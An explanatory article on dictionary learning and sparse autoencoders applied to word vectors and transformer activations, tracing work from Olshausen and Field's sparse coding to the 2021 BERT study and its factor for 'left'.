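# Dictionary learning on transformer activations before 2023

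## What is dictionary learning, and why use it on a transformer?

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each vector in a dataset as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The set is called the dictionary, and each direction is a dictionary element. Much of the early work was on photographs. In 2021 researchers applied dictionary learning to BERT, a transformer language model. Experiments in 2022 tested the sparse autoencoder, a version that needs less computation, on artificial data for which the experimenters knew the correct answer. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) calls sparse autoencoders the standard tool for extracting human-interpretable concepts from the internal activity of large models.

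### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. A word's activation vector is also called a contextualised embedding because it depends on the surrounding text. For example, "bank" gets different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans. Two kinds of activation vector come up most often in this literature. The residual stream, a central notion in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. MLP activations are the values of the hidden neurons in a layer's feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP).

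A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found the term hard to define and worked with three possible definitions. In the standard example, the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. When several features are active at once, the network adds their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Only this scaling and adding has to be linear. Whether a passage refers to a particular famous person may be a very complicated function of the text, but the network can still represent it along a single direction.

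Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one feature. Elhage and colleagues report that cleanly interpretable neurons seem rare in large language models. Polysemantic neurons occur even in MLP layers, where there is some reason to hope for one feature per neuron because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons' axes special. Word embeddings have no special axes, since one can apply an invertible linear map to them and undo it in the next set of weights without changing the model's output.

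Their proposed explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) note this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, citing a classical lemma of Johnson and Lindenstrauss. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. If features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any given input, the interference seldom does much harm. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, but said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

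### Why principal components are not enough

Principal component analysis (PCA), the most familiar way of looking for directions in data, fails when features are in superposition. It first finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the previous ones. This gives at most one direction per dimension, so if a 512-dimensional activation vector carries 5,000 features, PCA can return at most 512 directions. Because those directions must be orthogonal, there is little reason to expect even them to match features that overlap. Independent component analysis drops the requirement of orthogonality, but as Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) observed, it is also limited to one direction per input dimension.

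PCA also uses only pairwise correlations. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, computed the 64 principal components of 8 × 8-pixel patches cut from photographs of nature. They noted that noise with the same amplitude spectrum as the photographs, but with random phases, yields components that look identical. The components therefore did not capture the lines and edges that distinguish a photograph from noise.

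### The sparse coding objective

Dictionary learning starts from a different model of the data:

x = Φα + ε

Here x is an activation vector with n entries. Φ is the dictionary, a matrix whose m columns are the dictionary elements, each of length 1. The vector α holds m coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and ε is the part of x that Φα doesn't capture. A dictionary with m greater than n is overcomplete. Mencattini and colleagues use a version for present-day models in which m is much larger than n, at most k coefficients are non-zero for some k far smaller than m, and any two different elements have a small inner product.

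Only the vectors x are observable. Worse, an overcomplete Φ leaves α undetermined even for someone who knows Φ exactly, because the model gives n equations for m unknowns. Sparsity has to supply the missing constraint. The direct approach would be to look for the code with the fewest non-zero coefficients, but that problem is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient method for the general case, and a count of non-zero entries offers no useful gradient to follow. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. For N activation vectors, one looks for the dictionary and the codes that minimise

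Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Φαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ )

The first term measures squared reconstruction error. The constant λ sets how much error one will accept for a smaller penalty. The columns of Φ need a fixed length because otherwise doubling every element and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Minimising the sum also has a probabilistic interpretation. It amounts to finding the most probable codes if the unexplained part is Gaussian noise and the coefficients come independently from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Work on overcomplete codes in the 1990s used this interpretation; Lewicki and Sejnowski derived their learning algorithm from it in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*. It also makes it easier to see that, as Mencattini and colleagues point out, the sum treats each activation vector as unrelated to its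 neighbours, which is plainly false for adjacent patches of an image.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest overcomplete case has three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). According to Elhage and colleagues, this is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. PCA can't recover these vectors if the features have independent coefficients of equal variance, because the data then vary equally in every direction and any pair of perpendicular axes is as good as any other.

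The three vectors sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged. For example, the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (7, 5, 5) all give the point 2d₁ and therefore have the same squared error. Their L1 penalties are 2, 5 and 17, because adding a positive t to non-negative coefficients raises the penalty by 3t. The non-negative code with the smallest penalty has at least one coefficient equal to zero, since otherwise we could lower the penalty by subtracting the same amount from all three.

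Without the non-negativity constraint, the penalty can favour a feature that wasn't active. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1. The non-negative code is (1, 1, 0), with a penalty of 2. But d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so if negative coefficients are allowed, (0, 0, −1) gives the same point with a penalty of 1. Even with the constraint, the method recovers the true code only if that code is sparse. If all three features were active with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the method would still report (2, 0, 0).

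### Alternating between codes and dictionary

In practice Φ is unknown as well. With the dictionary held fixed, finding the codes is a convex problem, and with the codes held fixed, improving the dictionary is ordinary least squares with a constraint on length. Doing both at once is hard, so the classical procedure alternates:

1. Hold Φ fixed and, for each x, find the coefficients that minimise squared error plus penalty. This is sparse coding in the narrow sense, or sparse inference.
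2. Hold the coefficients fixed and adjust Φ to lower the squared error, keeping each column at length 1.

This scheme goes back to the 1996 work of Olshausen and Field, who wanted to explain simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edge-like patterns at a particular place, angle and scale. They modelled an image patch as a sum of basis functions, their name for dictionary elements, and scored each code by its squared error plus a sparseness cost. They tried three sparseness costs, including the absolute value, and all gave qualitatively similar results. For each image, they let the coefficients settle into equilibrium. A coefficient rises when its basis function matches the image, and falls when other active functions overlap with it and already account for the same structure. The sparseness cost lowers it further. Each basis function then takes a small step towards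 the part of the image that the current code fails to reconstruct, in proportion to its coefficient and averaged over many images.

They first ran the procedure on artificial images composed of known parts: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions (striped patches that fade out at the edges). In each case the learned functions matched the parts. These tests measured feature recovery, the agreement between a learned dictionary and the ground-truth features that generated the data, rather than reconstruction accuracy. After these tests, they trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, and the system settled after about 400,000 image presentations. Most of the resulting functions were small, oriented edge detectors much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. Because the ground-truth features of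 photographs are unknown, this resemblance had to stand in for a test of feature recovery. The ground-truth features of transformer activations are also unknown, and there is no equivalent of the visual cortex to compare the learned features with.

The 1996 dictionary had fewer elements than the patches had pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the overcomplete case, where the dictionary has more elements than pixels. When elements overlap, a sparse code uses only those it needs, so a coefficient is no longer a simple linear function of the input. Whether an element is used depends on which other elements could represent the same part of the input.

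### Replacing the inference step with an encoder

The first of the two steps is expensive. It solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector, during training and again for any new vector that someone wants to decode, and a language model produces one such vector per token at every layer. A sparse autoencoder learns a single function that does the inference in one pass:

α̂ = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Φα̂ + c

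The encoder multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the input from these coefficients, with an optional bias c, and the columns of its weight matrix are the dictionary. Gradient descent trains all these parameters together on the same sum of squared error and L1 penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes this design, with small changes to the biases, as the baseline for work on language models.

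Sparse autoencoders are older than their use on transformers, though they did not always take this form. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* lists versions that pushed the hidden biases down or steered each hidden unit's average activity towards a small target such as 0.05. It notes that few papers used the L1 penalty, despite its obvious connection to sparse coding. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) made this connection more concrete by pointing out that a ReLU with a bias behaves like a one-sided "shrink" function, which subtracts a threshold from its input and returns zero for anything below it. If the dictionary elements are orthogonal and the coefficients non-negative, this function solves the L1 problem exactly in one encoder pass. Each coefficient is the inner product of x with its element, minus λ/2, or zero if the result is negative.

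The encoder does lose accuracy when dictionary elements overlap, as the example in the plane shows. To recover the strength of feature 1 from every mixture of features 1 and 2, the corresponding row of W must have an inner product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. Mixtures of features 1 and 3 also require an inner product of 0 with d₃. But d₂ and d₃ span the plane, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to both, and its inner product with d₁ is 0. An optimiser that handles each point separately avoids this problem. O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that when two or more features can be active together, an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity must fall short of the best sparse code, even under conditions where exact recovery is possible. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap, after "amortised inference", the statisticians' term for learning one function in place of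 many separate optimisations.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic data, with 16 sources represented in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, full sparse coding matched the true coefficients more than 10% better than the autoencoder did, and its dictionary was better by about the same margin. It had no such advantage on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019. There, an iterative method with 100 inference steps per batch reconstructed the activations slightly worse than the autoencoder (a normalised error of 0.070 against 0.061), and its features were about as interpretable. The researchers attribute this to an implementation they had not tuned for that scale, which is plausible but does not settle the question. One compromise is to keep the autoencoder's dictionary and optimise only the coefficients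 when an accurate code is needed.

### The cost of the L1 penalty

The penalty does more than select among codes. Consider one feature whose true strength is 2, and let a be the coefficient the method assigns to it. With λ = 1, the method minimises

(2 − a)² + a

The derivative, −2(2 − a) + 1, is zero at a = 1.5. The total loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 for perfect reconstruction at a = 2. In general, the coefficient is λ/2 too small, and a feature whose true strength is below λ/2 gets a coefficient of zero. This error, called shrinkage, is systematic, so more data will not remove it.

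Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the effect in a small synthetic model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. He kept a trained L1 autoencoder's choice of active elements for each input and refitted only their magnitudes. The magnitudes rose by 22.5%, which closed 91% of the autoencoder's reconstruction gap. The same procedure changed the magnitudes by only 0.05% for an autoencoder that has no L1 penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients. So most of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap in this toy setting came from magnitudes that were too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn against relying on such a repair in general, because training under the penalty can also give the encoder and the dictionary worse directions, which rescaling can't fix. Their remedy, the gated autoencoder, uses one path to decide which elements are active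 and another to estimate their strength, and applies the penalty only to the first. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists thresholded activations and a fixed number of active elements among the other remedies.

A weaker penalty would shrink the coefficients less, but in Bal's results it also led the autoencoder to recover fewer features. He counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary element had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, where 1 means the same direction. At λ = 0.003, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003, and recovered 15% of the features. At λ = 0.1, the error was more than four times as large, but the autoencoder recovered 77%.

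## What had been decomposed before the 2021 study?

Before the 2021 study of BERT, researchers had mostly applied dictionary learning to static word vectors, which represent a word with the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from large collections of text, based on which words appear near each other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes extracting features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, counts early work on neural embeddings among the foundations of current research on sparse autoencoders.

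### Sparse codes for words

The individual numbers in a word vector rarely mean anything to a human reader. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) wanted vectors that looked more like the discrete word classes of linguistic theory. They learned a dictionary of 3,000 elements from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. In the resulting codes, 91% of the coefficients were zero. They did the same with three other sets of word vectors.

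Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to check whether people could interpret the dictionary elements. A judge sees five words. Four have the highest coefficients on one element, and the fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half for that element but near the top for another. If the element has a recognisable theme, the intruder should stand out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three judges found the intruder in 57% of cases for the original dimensions and 71% for the sparse ones. The test used the dimensions with the highest variance, so these figures may not hold for a typical dimension.

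Faruqui and colleagues also measured usefulness by training simple classifiers on the vectors, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or sorting questions by type. Averaged over seven benchmarks and all four sets of vectors, the sparse codes scored 4.2 points higher than the originals. This is good evidence that a classifier can use the codes easily, but weak evidence that the decomposition is correct. In a variant with non-negative coefficients, they replaced every non-zero coefficient with a 1, which removed the information about how much of each element a word contains, and the average score rose by another 0.6 points.

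### Word vectors as sums of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave a reason to expect that a word vector is a sum of parts. They started from a simple model in which each point in a text has a topic, or "discourse", represented by a vector c. The probability that the word w appears at that point is proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the vector for w, so words whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as c are likely to appear.

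Under this model, they show that v_w is approximately a linear transformation of the average vector of the text surrounding w, and that the transformation is the same for every word. Now suppose that w has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times. The average over all the surrounding text is then a weighted average of the surroundings of each sense, and a linear transformation preserves the weights. It follows that

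v_w ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s₂

Here v_s₁ and v_s₂ are the vectors the two senses would have had if someone had labelled every occurrence by sense and treated the senses as separate words. If 60% of the occurrences of "tie" referred to clothing and 40% to a drawn match, its vector would be about 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the match vector.

The researchers tested this prediction with artificial words whose senses they knew. They picked random pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new token throughout the text, and trained a vector for that token. With 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors for the new tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.77. These results strongly support the claim that an ambiguous word's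 vector is a sum of its sense vectors. They do not show whether dictionary learning can recover the senses, because the researchers computed each sum from sense vectors they already had.

Finding the senses is harder, since there are infinitely many ways to write the vector for "tie" as a sum of other vectors. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring words to share directions, so the clothing sense of "tie" should use the same direction as "jacket" and "shoe". They learned about 2,000 directions, which they called discourse atoms, from vectors with 300 entries. Instead of using an L1 penalty, they limited each word to five atoms and used k-SVD, a standard algorithm for this version of the problem. They allowed negative coefficients, but most came out non-negative.

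The words nearest to an atom indicate its meaning. Of the five atoms for "tie", one lies near "trousers" and "blouse", two lie near words about sports results, and one lies near "wires" and "cables". The fifth, near "operatic" and "soprano", is a mistake, and the researchers note that the last atom or two are often wrong. Roughly 100 of the 2,000 atoms seemed to have no meaning.

They evaluated the method partly with a test they called a police lineup. The algorithm received a word with several meanings and a list of 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it returned four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, similar to the performance of graduate students who were not native English speakers. The atoms account for only part of this performance, because the scoring formula also used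 the original word vector, since 2,000 atoms are too few to separate all the senses in an English dictionary. On a standard benchmark for grouping short texts by the sense of a shared word, the method scored higher than a recent competitor on one measure and lower on the other.

The researchers chose 2,000 atoms using a different kind of check. They ran the algorithm several times from random starting points, and a large fraction of the atoms from one run had a close match in another. This agreement makes it unlikely that most atoms are accidents of initialisation. It can't rule out a systematic error, which would reappear in every run, like the false −d₃ in the earlier example of three directions in a plane.

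### An autoencoder for word vectors

Researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors before they trained them on transformer activations. In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained one to map 300-dimensional GloVe or word2vec vectors to 1,000 hidden units and back. They added noise to the inputs during training and used an activation function that keeps every hidden value between 0 and 1.

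Their sparsity constraint had two parts. The first penalised any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary was above 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty by being weakly active on every word, so the second part added a penalty of a(1 − a) for each activation a. This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and largest when a is 0.5, which pushes units to be fully on or off. They also tried an L1 penalty, but to get equally coherent units they had to make it so strong that reconstruction got worse. They point out that the L1 penalty depends only on the total amount of activity, so it is the same whether one unit is active for every word or the words are divided between two units.

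In a word intrusion test with online workers, the original GloVe dimensions scored 23%, barely better than guessing, and the autoencoder's units scored 68%. For word2vec, the scores were 26% and 75%. The method of Faruqui and colleagues, with its dictionary cut to 1,000 elements to match, scored only 28% on GloVe and 42% on word2vec. Both scores are much lower than the 71% that Faruqui and colleagues had reported, probably in part because this test sampled dimensions at random instead of choosing those with high variance. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had tuned theirs on a word-similarity benchmark.

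More readable codes were not consistently more useful. The researchers tested both kinds of sparse code on seven tasks with each set of word vectors, and the codes of Faruqui and colleagues did better in 8 of the 14 comparisons. Giving the autoencoder 2,000 or more hidden units made its codes more readable but severely reduced their performance on the tasks. Subramanian and colleagues also describe the extreme case, in which every word has its own unit. The units would be perfectly easy to interpret, but the code would contain only the word's identity. A high intrusion score is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found the structure of the vectors.

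### The decomposition of "apple"

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, came closest to the 2021 study's method. The team included Bruno Olshausen, who had developed sparse coding for photographs in the 1990s. They learned 1,000 dictionary elements, which they called word factors, from word vectors with 300 entries. The coefficients had to be non-negative and carried an L1 penalty, so the number of active factors could vary from word to word. Each training step used FISTA, a fast iterative algorithm for L1 problems, to find the coefficients for a batch of 100 words, then updated the dictionary once. Training took two to three hours on one graphics card.

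Their decomposition of "apple" has four main parts:

v_apple ≈ a₁φ_dessert + a₂φ_organism + a₃φ_fruit + a₄φ_mobile/IT + smaller terms

Each φ is a word factor of length 1 and each a is a positive coefficient. The algorithm finds only the directions and the coefficients, so the researchers named the factors themselves. For each factor, they listed the words on which it was most active, giving more weight to common words, and looked for a shared theme. The list for the mobile/IT factor starts with "ipad", "iphone", "ios", "itunes" and "apple", and the list for the fruit factor includes "pears", "oranges" and "apple". They found no theme for somewhat less than 10% of the factors.

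Arora and colleagues' argument explains why the vector for "apple" contains both fruit and mobile/IT, because the vector averages over text about the food and text about the company. But dessert, organism and fruit are aspects of one sense of the word, or settings where it comes up, rather than three separate senses. Zhang and colleagues guess that each factor corresponds to a category of surrounding text, which would explain both cases.

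The word "king" provides some evidence for this guess. It had a clear bedding factor in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, presumably because of king-size beds, but not in GloVe vectors trained only on Wikipedia. The researchers counted words in Wikipedia and found that "king" appeared near the main words of the royal factor more than 30 times as often as near those of the bedding factor. In this single example, the decomposition agrees with an independent check of the training text.

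Zhang and colleagues also edited word vectors directly. In selected examples, adding four times the female factor to "king" gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was "queen", and subtracting four times the military factor from "soldier" led to "man". Analogy questions, usually answered by vector arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, provided a more systematic test. When they also required the answer to be more active on the relevant group of factors, accuracy with GloVe rose from 72.7% to 78.0%. Some of this gain may come from extra information, since this filter compares each candidate answer with other words from the same set of questions.

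*Word Equations* (2020) used existing words and grammatical properties as dictionary elements rather than learned factors, so every element had a name from the start. Its code for "carbon" begins with 0.79 × "nitrogen" − 0.38 × capitalisation + 0.3 × "fossil". Both this code and a sum of learned factors make sense to a reader, but the two methods divide word vectors into different parts, so choosing between them requires evidence other than readability.

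### From word vectors to transformers

Static vectors mix the senses of a word, but contextualised embeddings can separate them. Zhang and colleagues named dictionary learning on such embeddings as a next step and mentioned preliminary results suggesting that their method also worked on transformers. The 2021 study of BERT, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, cites their paper along with those of Faruqui and Arora.

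In 2020, Berend applied sparse coding to contextualised embeddings for word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a particular sentence, and found that the sparse codes helped with this in English. This test is stricter than asking people whether a list of words looks coherent, because each answer is right or wrong. But the correct answers come from human distinctions between senses. A good score shows that the codes contain these distinctions in an accessible form, but not that the transformer itself represents them with the same directions.

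Alammar (2021), in *Ecco*, decomposed MLP activations instead. Ecco is a software library for inspecting transformers such as GPT-2 and BERT. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. The original table has a row for each neuron and a column for each token in a passage. One smaller table records how strongly each neuron belongs to each factor, and the other how active each factor is on each token. The paper appeared a few months after the BERT study, but Alammar had published the interactive display of factors in 2020.

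Alammar illustrates the method by reducing 18,432 neurons to 10 factors, which is also the default number in Ecco's documentation. The purpose is to summarise groups of neurons that fire together. Unlike an overcomplete dictionary, one with so few elements cannot separate thousands of features in superposition. The method also has no sparsity penalty, only the requirement that all numbers be non-negative.

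In the main example, Alammar extracted ten factors from the first layer's response to a passage of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One factor seemed to follow pronouns, and others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage. He identified these patterns by eye. In a more careful experiment in the same paper, he trained linear classifiers to predict parts of speech from BERT's MLP activations, then repeated the training with randomly assigned labels to measure how much the classifiers could memorise. Their accuracy on the real labels was between 85% and 95%, depending on the layer. But this experiment used all the neurons in each layer and did not test the factors.

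Nobody could test whether any of these methods recovered the true features of real data, for the same reason as with photographs. Transformers allow another kind of test because each layer passes its results on to the next. A researcher can remove one factor's contribution from an activation vector and see whether the model's output changes as expected from the factor's name. This isn't possible with static word vectors, which have no later layers to use them. Disambiguation scores and displays of active tokens don't provide this evidence. Alammar recommended using visualisations to form hypotheses that further experiments could prove false.

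## What did the 2021 study find inside BERT?

Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun posted *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* in March 2021 and published it at a workshop that June. They learned a single dictionary from the activation vectors of every layer of BERT, then looked at the text on which each dictionary element, which they called a transformer factor, was most active. Some factors matched a use of a particular word, some matched a type of phrase, and some matched a property of a whole passage.

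### Objections to probing classifiers

At the time, most researchers who wanted to know what a transformer represents used probing classifiers. They trained a small classifier to predict a label, such as part of speech, from a layer's activation vectors, and treated high accuracy as evidence that the layer contains this information. Alammar's experiment with parts of speech used the same approach.

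Yun and colleagues had three objections to probing. Most of the labels are too simple to reveal what a large model can do. Because somebody has to supply the labels, a probe can only confirm structure that linguists already know about. It is also hard to tell from a probe where in the network the information was learned.

Dictionary learning does not need labels, because researchers name the patterns after the algorithm finds them. This could reveal patterns that nobody had thought to look for. However, researchers cannot check the names against correct answers, as they can with a probe's prediction for each word, and a person who reads a list of sentences can always find some name that fits.

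### One dictionary for all layers

The researchers used the 12-layer version of BERT, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and kept its weights frozen. They modeled each activation vector x with sparse coding, as x = Φα + ε, where the coefficients in α cannot be negative. The "linear superposition" in the paper's subtitle refers to the weighted sum Φα, not to superposition as Elhage and colleagues use the term.

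Researchers could learn a separate dictionary for each layer, but Yun and colleagues pooled the vectors from all layers and learned one. They justified this by BERT's skip connections, which add the input of each block to its output. If h₀ is the vector that enters the first layer and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the changes made by successive layers, then after layer l

h_l = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_l

Whatever layer 2 adds is still part of the sum at layer 9, so the same factors should appear at many layers. With a shared dictionary, researchers can follow a factor through the network without guessing which elements of separate dictionaries correspond.

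The equation holds only approximately for BERT, because the network normalises the vector after each addition and rescales its entries. Earlier contributions remain, but they can shrink or change direction. If the direction representing a property changed greatly halfway through the network, the shared dictionary would need two elements for that property, and neither would show it across all layers.

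### Finding the codes with FISTA

To find the code for a vector, the researchers minimised

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, with every coefficient in α at least zero

They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. Because of the factor of ½, the shrinkage here is λ rather than λ/2 as in the earlier example. Shrinkage of 0.27 hardly affects the strongest activations in the paper, one of which is 9.5, but it removes isolated features weaker than 0.27.

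The researchers solved this problem with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009. It starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats these steps, where β is the current guess:

1. Compute the residual, x − Φβ, which is the part of the vector that the guess fails to explain.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every dictionary element. A large value means that the element could explain some of what is missing.
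3. Subtract λ from each inner product, multiply by a step size η, and add the result to the element's coefficient. If this makes the coefficient negative, set it to zero.
4. Form the next guess by moving a little further in the direction in which the coefficients have just changed.

Steps 1 to 3 amount to one formula:

α_new = max(0, β + η(Φᵀ(x − Φβ) − λ))

To guarantee convergence, η should be no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ. Step 4 makes the algorithm faster. After k iterations, the objective's distance from its best possible value is at most proportional to 1/k², compared with 1/k without this step.

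A small example shows why one iteration isn't enough. Let the dictionary contain d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), with cosine similarity 0.8, and let x = 2d₁, so that only the first feature is present. The inner products of x with d₁ and d₂ are 2 and 1.6. With λ = 0.27 and η = 1/1.8, the first iteration gives coefficients of 0.96 and 0.74, which wrongly makes the second feature look active. But these coefficients already explain most of x, and the residual's inner product with d₂ is only 0.09. This is less than the penalty of 0.27, so the second iteration lowers the coefficient of d₂ to 0.64, while raising that of d₁ to 1.06. The coefficients eventually settle at 1.73 and 0, which removes the false feature but leaves the true one too small by λ.

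### Training the dictionary

In each training step, the researchers ran 1,000 iterations of FISTA on a batch of 200 activation vectors. About 300 would usually have been enough, but they wanted to avoid numerical problems. They then held the codes fixed and updated the dictionary once, keeping the length of each element at or below 1. To speed up learning, they divided the gradient by an estimate of the curvature. They repeated this 200,000 times, which took about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

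Common words could dominate a dictionary trained in this way, since a random batch contains many copies of "the" and "a". To prevent this, Yun and colleagues gave each vector a weight of 1/√f, where f is the frequency of its token. If this weight multiplies the reconstruction error, the squared error gets a weight of 1/f, and every word has the same total influence, proportional to f × 1/f = 1. In the printed formula, the weights instead multiply the coefficients, in a position where the matrix dimensions don't match. The interpretation here is based on the researchers' stated aim of having every word contribute equally.

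Neither the paper nor its appendices give the size of the dictionary. The researchers write only that a dictionary typically has more elements than the vectors have dimensions. Their public website accepts factor numbers from 0 to 531. If those 532 factors were the whole dictionary, it would have fewer elements than BERT's 768 dimensions and so would not be overcomplete, but the website may show only a selection.

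The paper also omits the source of the text. It is probably WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The printed excerpts have Wikipedia-style headings and hyphens enclosed in "@" signs, which are typical of that collection. This source would also explain why so many factors concern football seasons, warships, pop singles and baseball players' lives. A dictionary trained on the same model with different text might contain quite different factors.

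### Top contexts and importance scores

To interpret a factor, the researchers searched a layer's activation vectors and collected the 1,000 with the largest coefficients for that factor, each from a different text sequence. They then read some of the sequences and looked for a common theme.

They also gave each factor an importance score at each layer, which is the average of those 1,000 coefficients. They plotted the score against the layer number and used the curve's peak to estimate where in the network the factor emerges. Factors whose curves peaked in the early layers and then slowly declined usually matched particular uses of words. The researchers called these factors low-level. Most factors that peaked after layer 6 matched patterns in phrases, sentences or longer passages.

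The importance score measures the strength of a factor's largest activations, but not how often the factor is active. A factor active on only 1,000 tokens could have the same score as one active on every token. The score could also change if activation vectors were longer in some layers than in others, and the researchers don't mention correcting for this.

The curves are fairly smooth. Yun and colleagues take this as evidence that a feature learned in an early layer persists to the end, with decreasing weight as more features join the sum, and that abstract features develop gradually. The smoothness supports their decision to pool the layers. If each layer used unrelated directions, most factors would probably be strong at one layer and weak at the next.

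For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to individual entries of the activation vectors. The curves for these entries showed no pattern, and the entries were not semantically meaningful. This makes it less likely that readers can find a theme in the top contexts of any direction. But the test was weak, because there was already good evidence that single entries of word vectors are rarely meaningful. The researchers did not try principal components or a dictionary of random directions, which would have been harder tests.

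### The factor for "left"

Factor 30 provides the paper's strongest quantitative evidence. Its top contexts all contain the word "left". At layer 0, they mix different senses, such as the direction and the past tense of "leave". By layer 2, most have the sense of leaving or exiting, and by layer 4, according to the researchers, all of them do.

They tested factor 30 on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts in which people have labelled every word's part of speech. At layer 0, its average coefficient was the same whether "left" was a verb or not. At layer 2 it was higher for verbs, and at layer 4 a single threshold separated the two groups almost perfectly. The numbering suggests that layer 0 is BERT's input embedding, which would explain the lack of a difference there, since the network would not yet have combined the word with its context.

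The researchers then trained a logistic regression to decide whether "left" was a verb, using only the coefficient of factor 30 at layer 4. They compared this classifier with two part-of-speech taggers. In the table, precision is the percentage of predicted verbs that really were verbs, recall is the percentage of verbs that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
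|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

Yun and colleagues found it "pretty fascinating" that one factor did better than two classifiers trained with labelled data. The result is impressive, but this description overstates it, because the lead over fine-tuned BERT is only 0.2 points of F1 and fine-tuned BERT has the higher precision. If the corpus contained 500 verb uses of "left", three sentences would account for the difference in recall. The researchers don't report the number of sentences, or whether they tested the regression on sentences it wasn't trained on. The regression also learned from labels, although only to set a threshold and a slope. It had to handle only one word, while the taggers have to handle every word in the language.

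Good evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the algorithm, without seeing any labels, found a direction that separates verb uses of "left" from other uses about as well as a specialised tagger does. A comparison with a classifier trained on all 768 entries of the same activation vectors would have shown how much of the available information factor 30 captures. That classifier and the regression on factor 30 are both probes, but the regression is new in that it uses a direction dictionary learning found before anyone specified the classification task.

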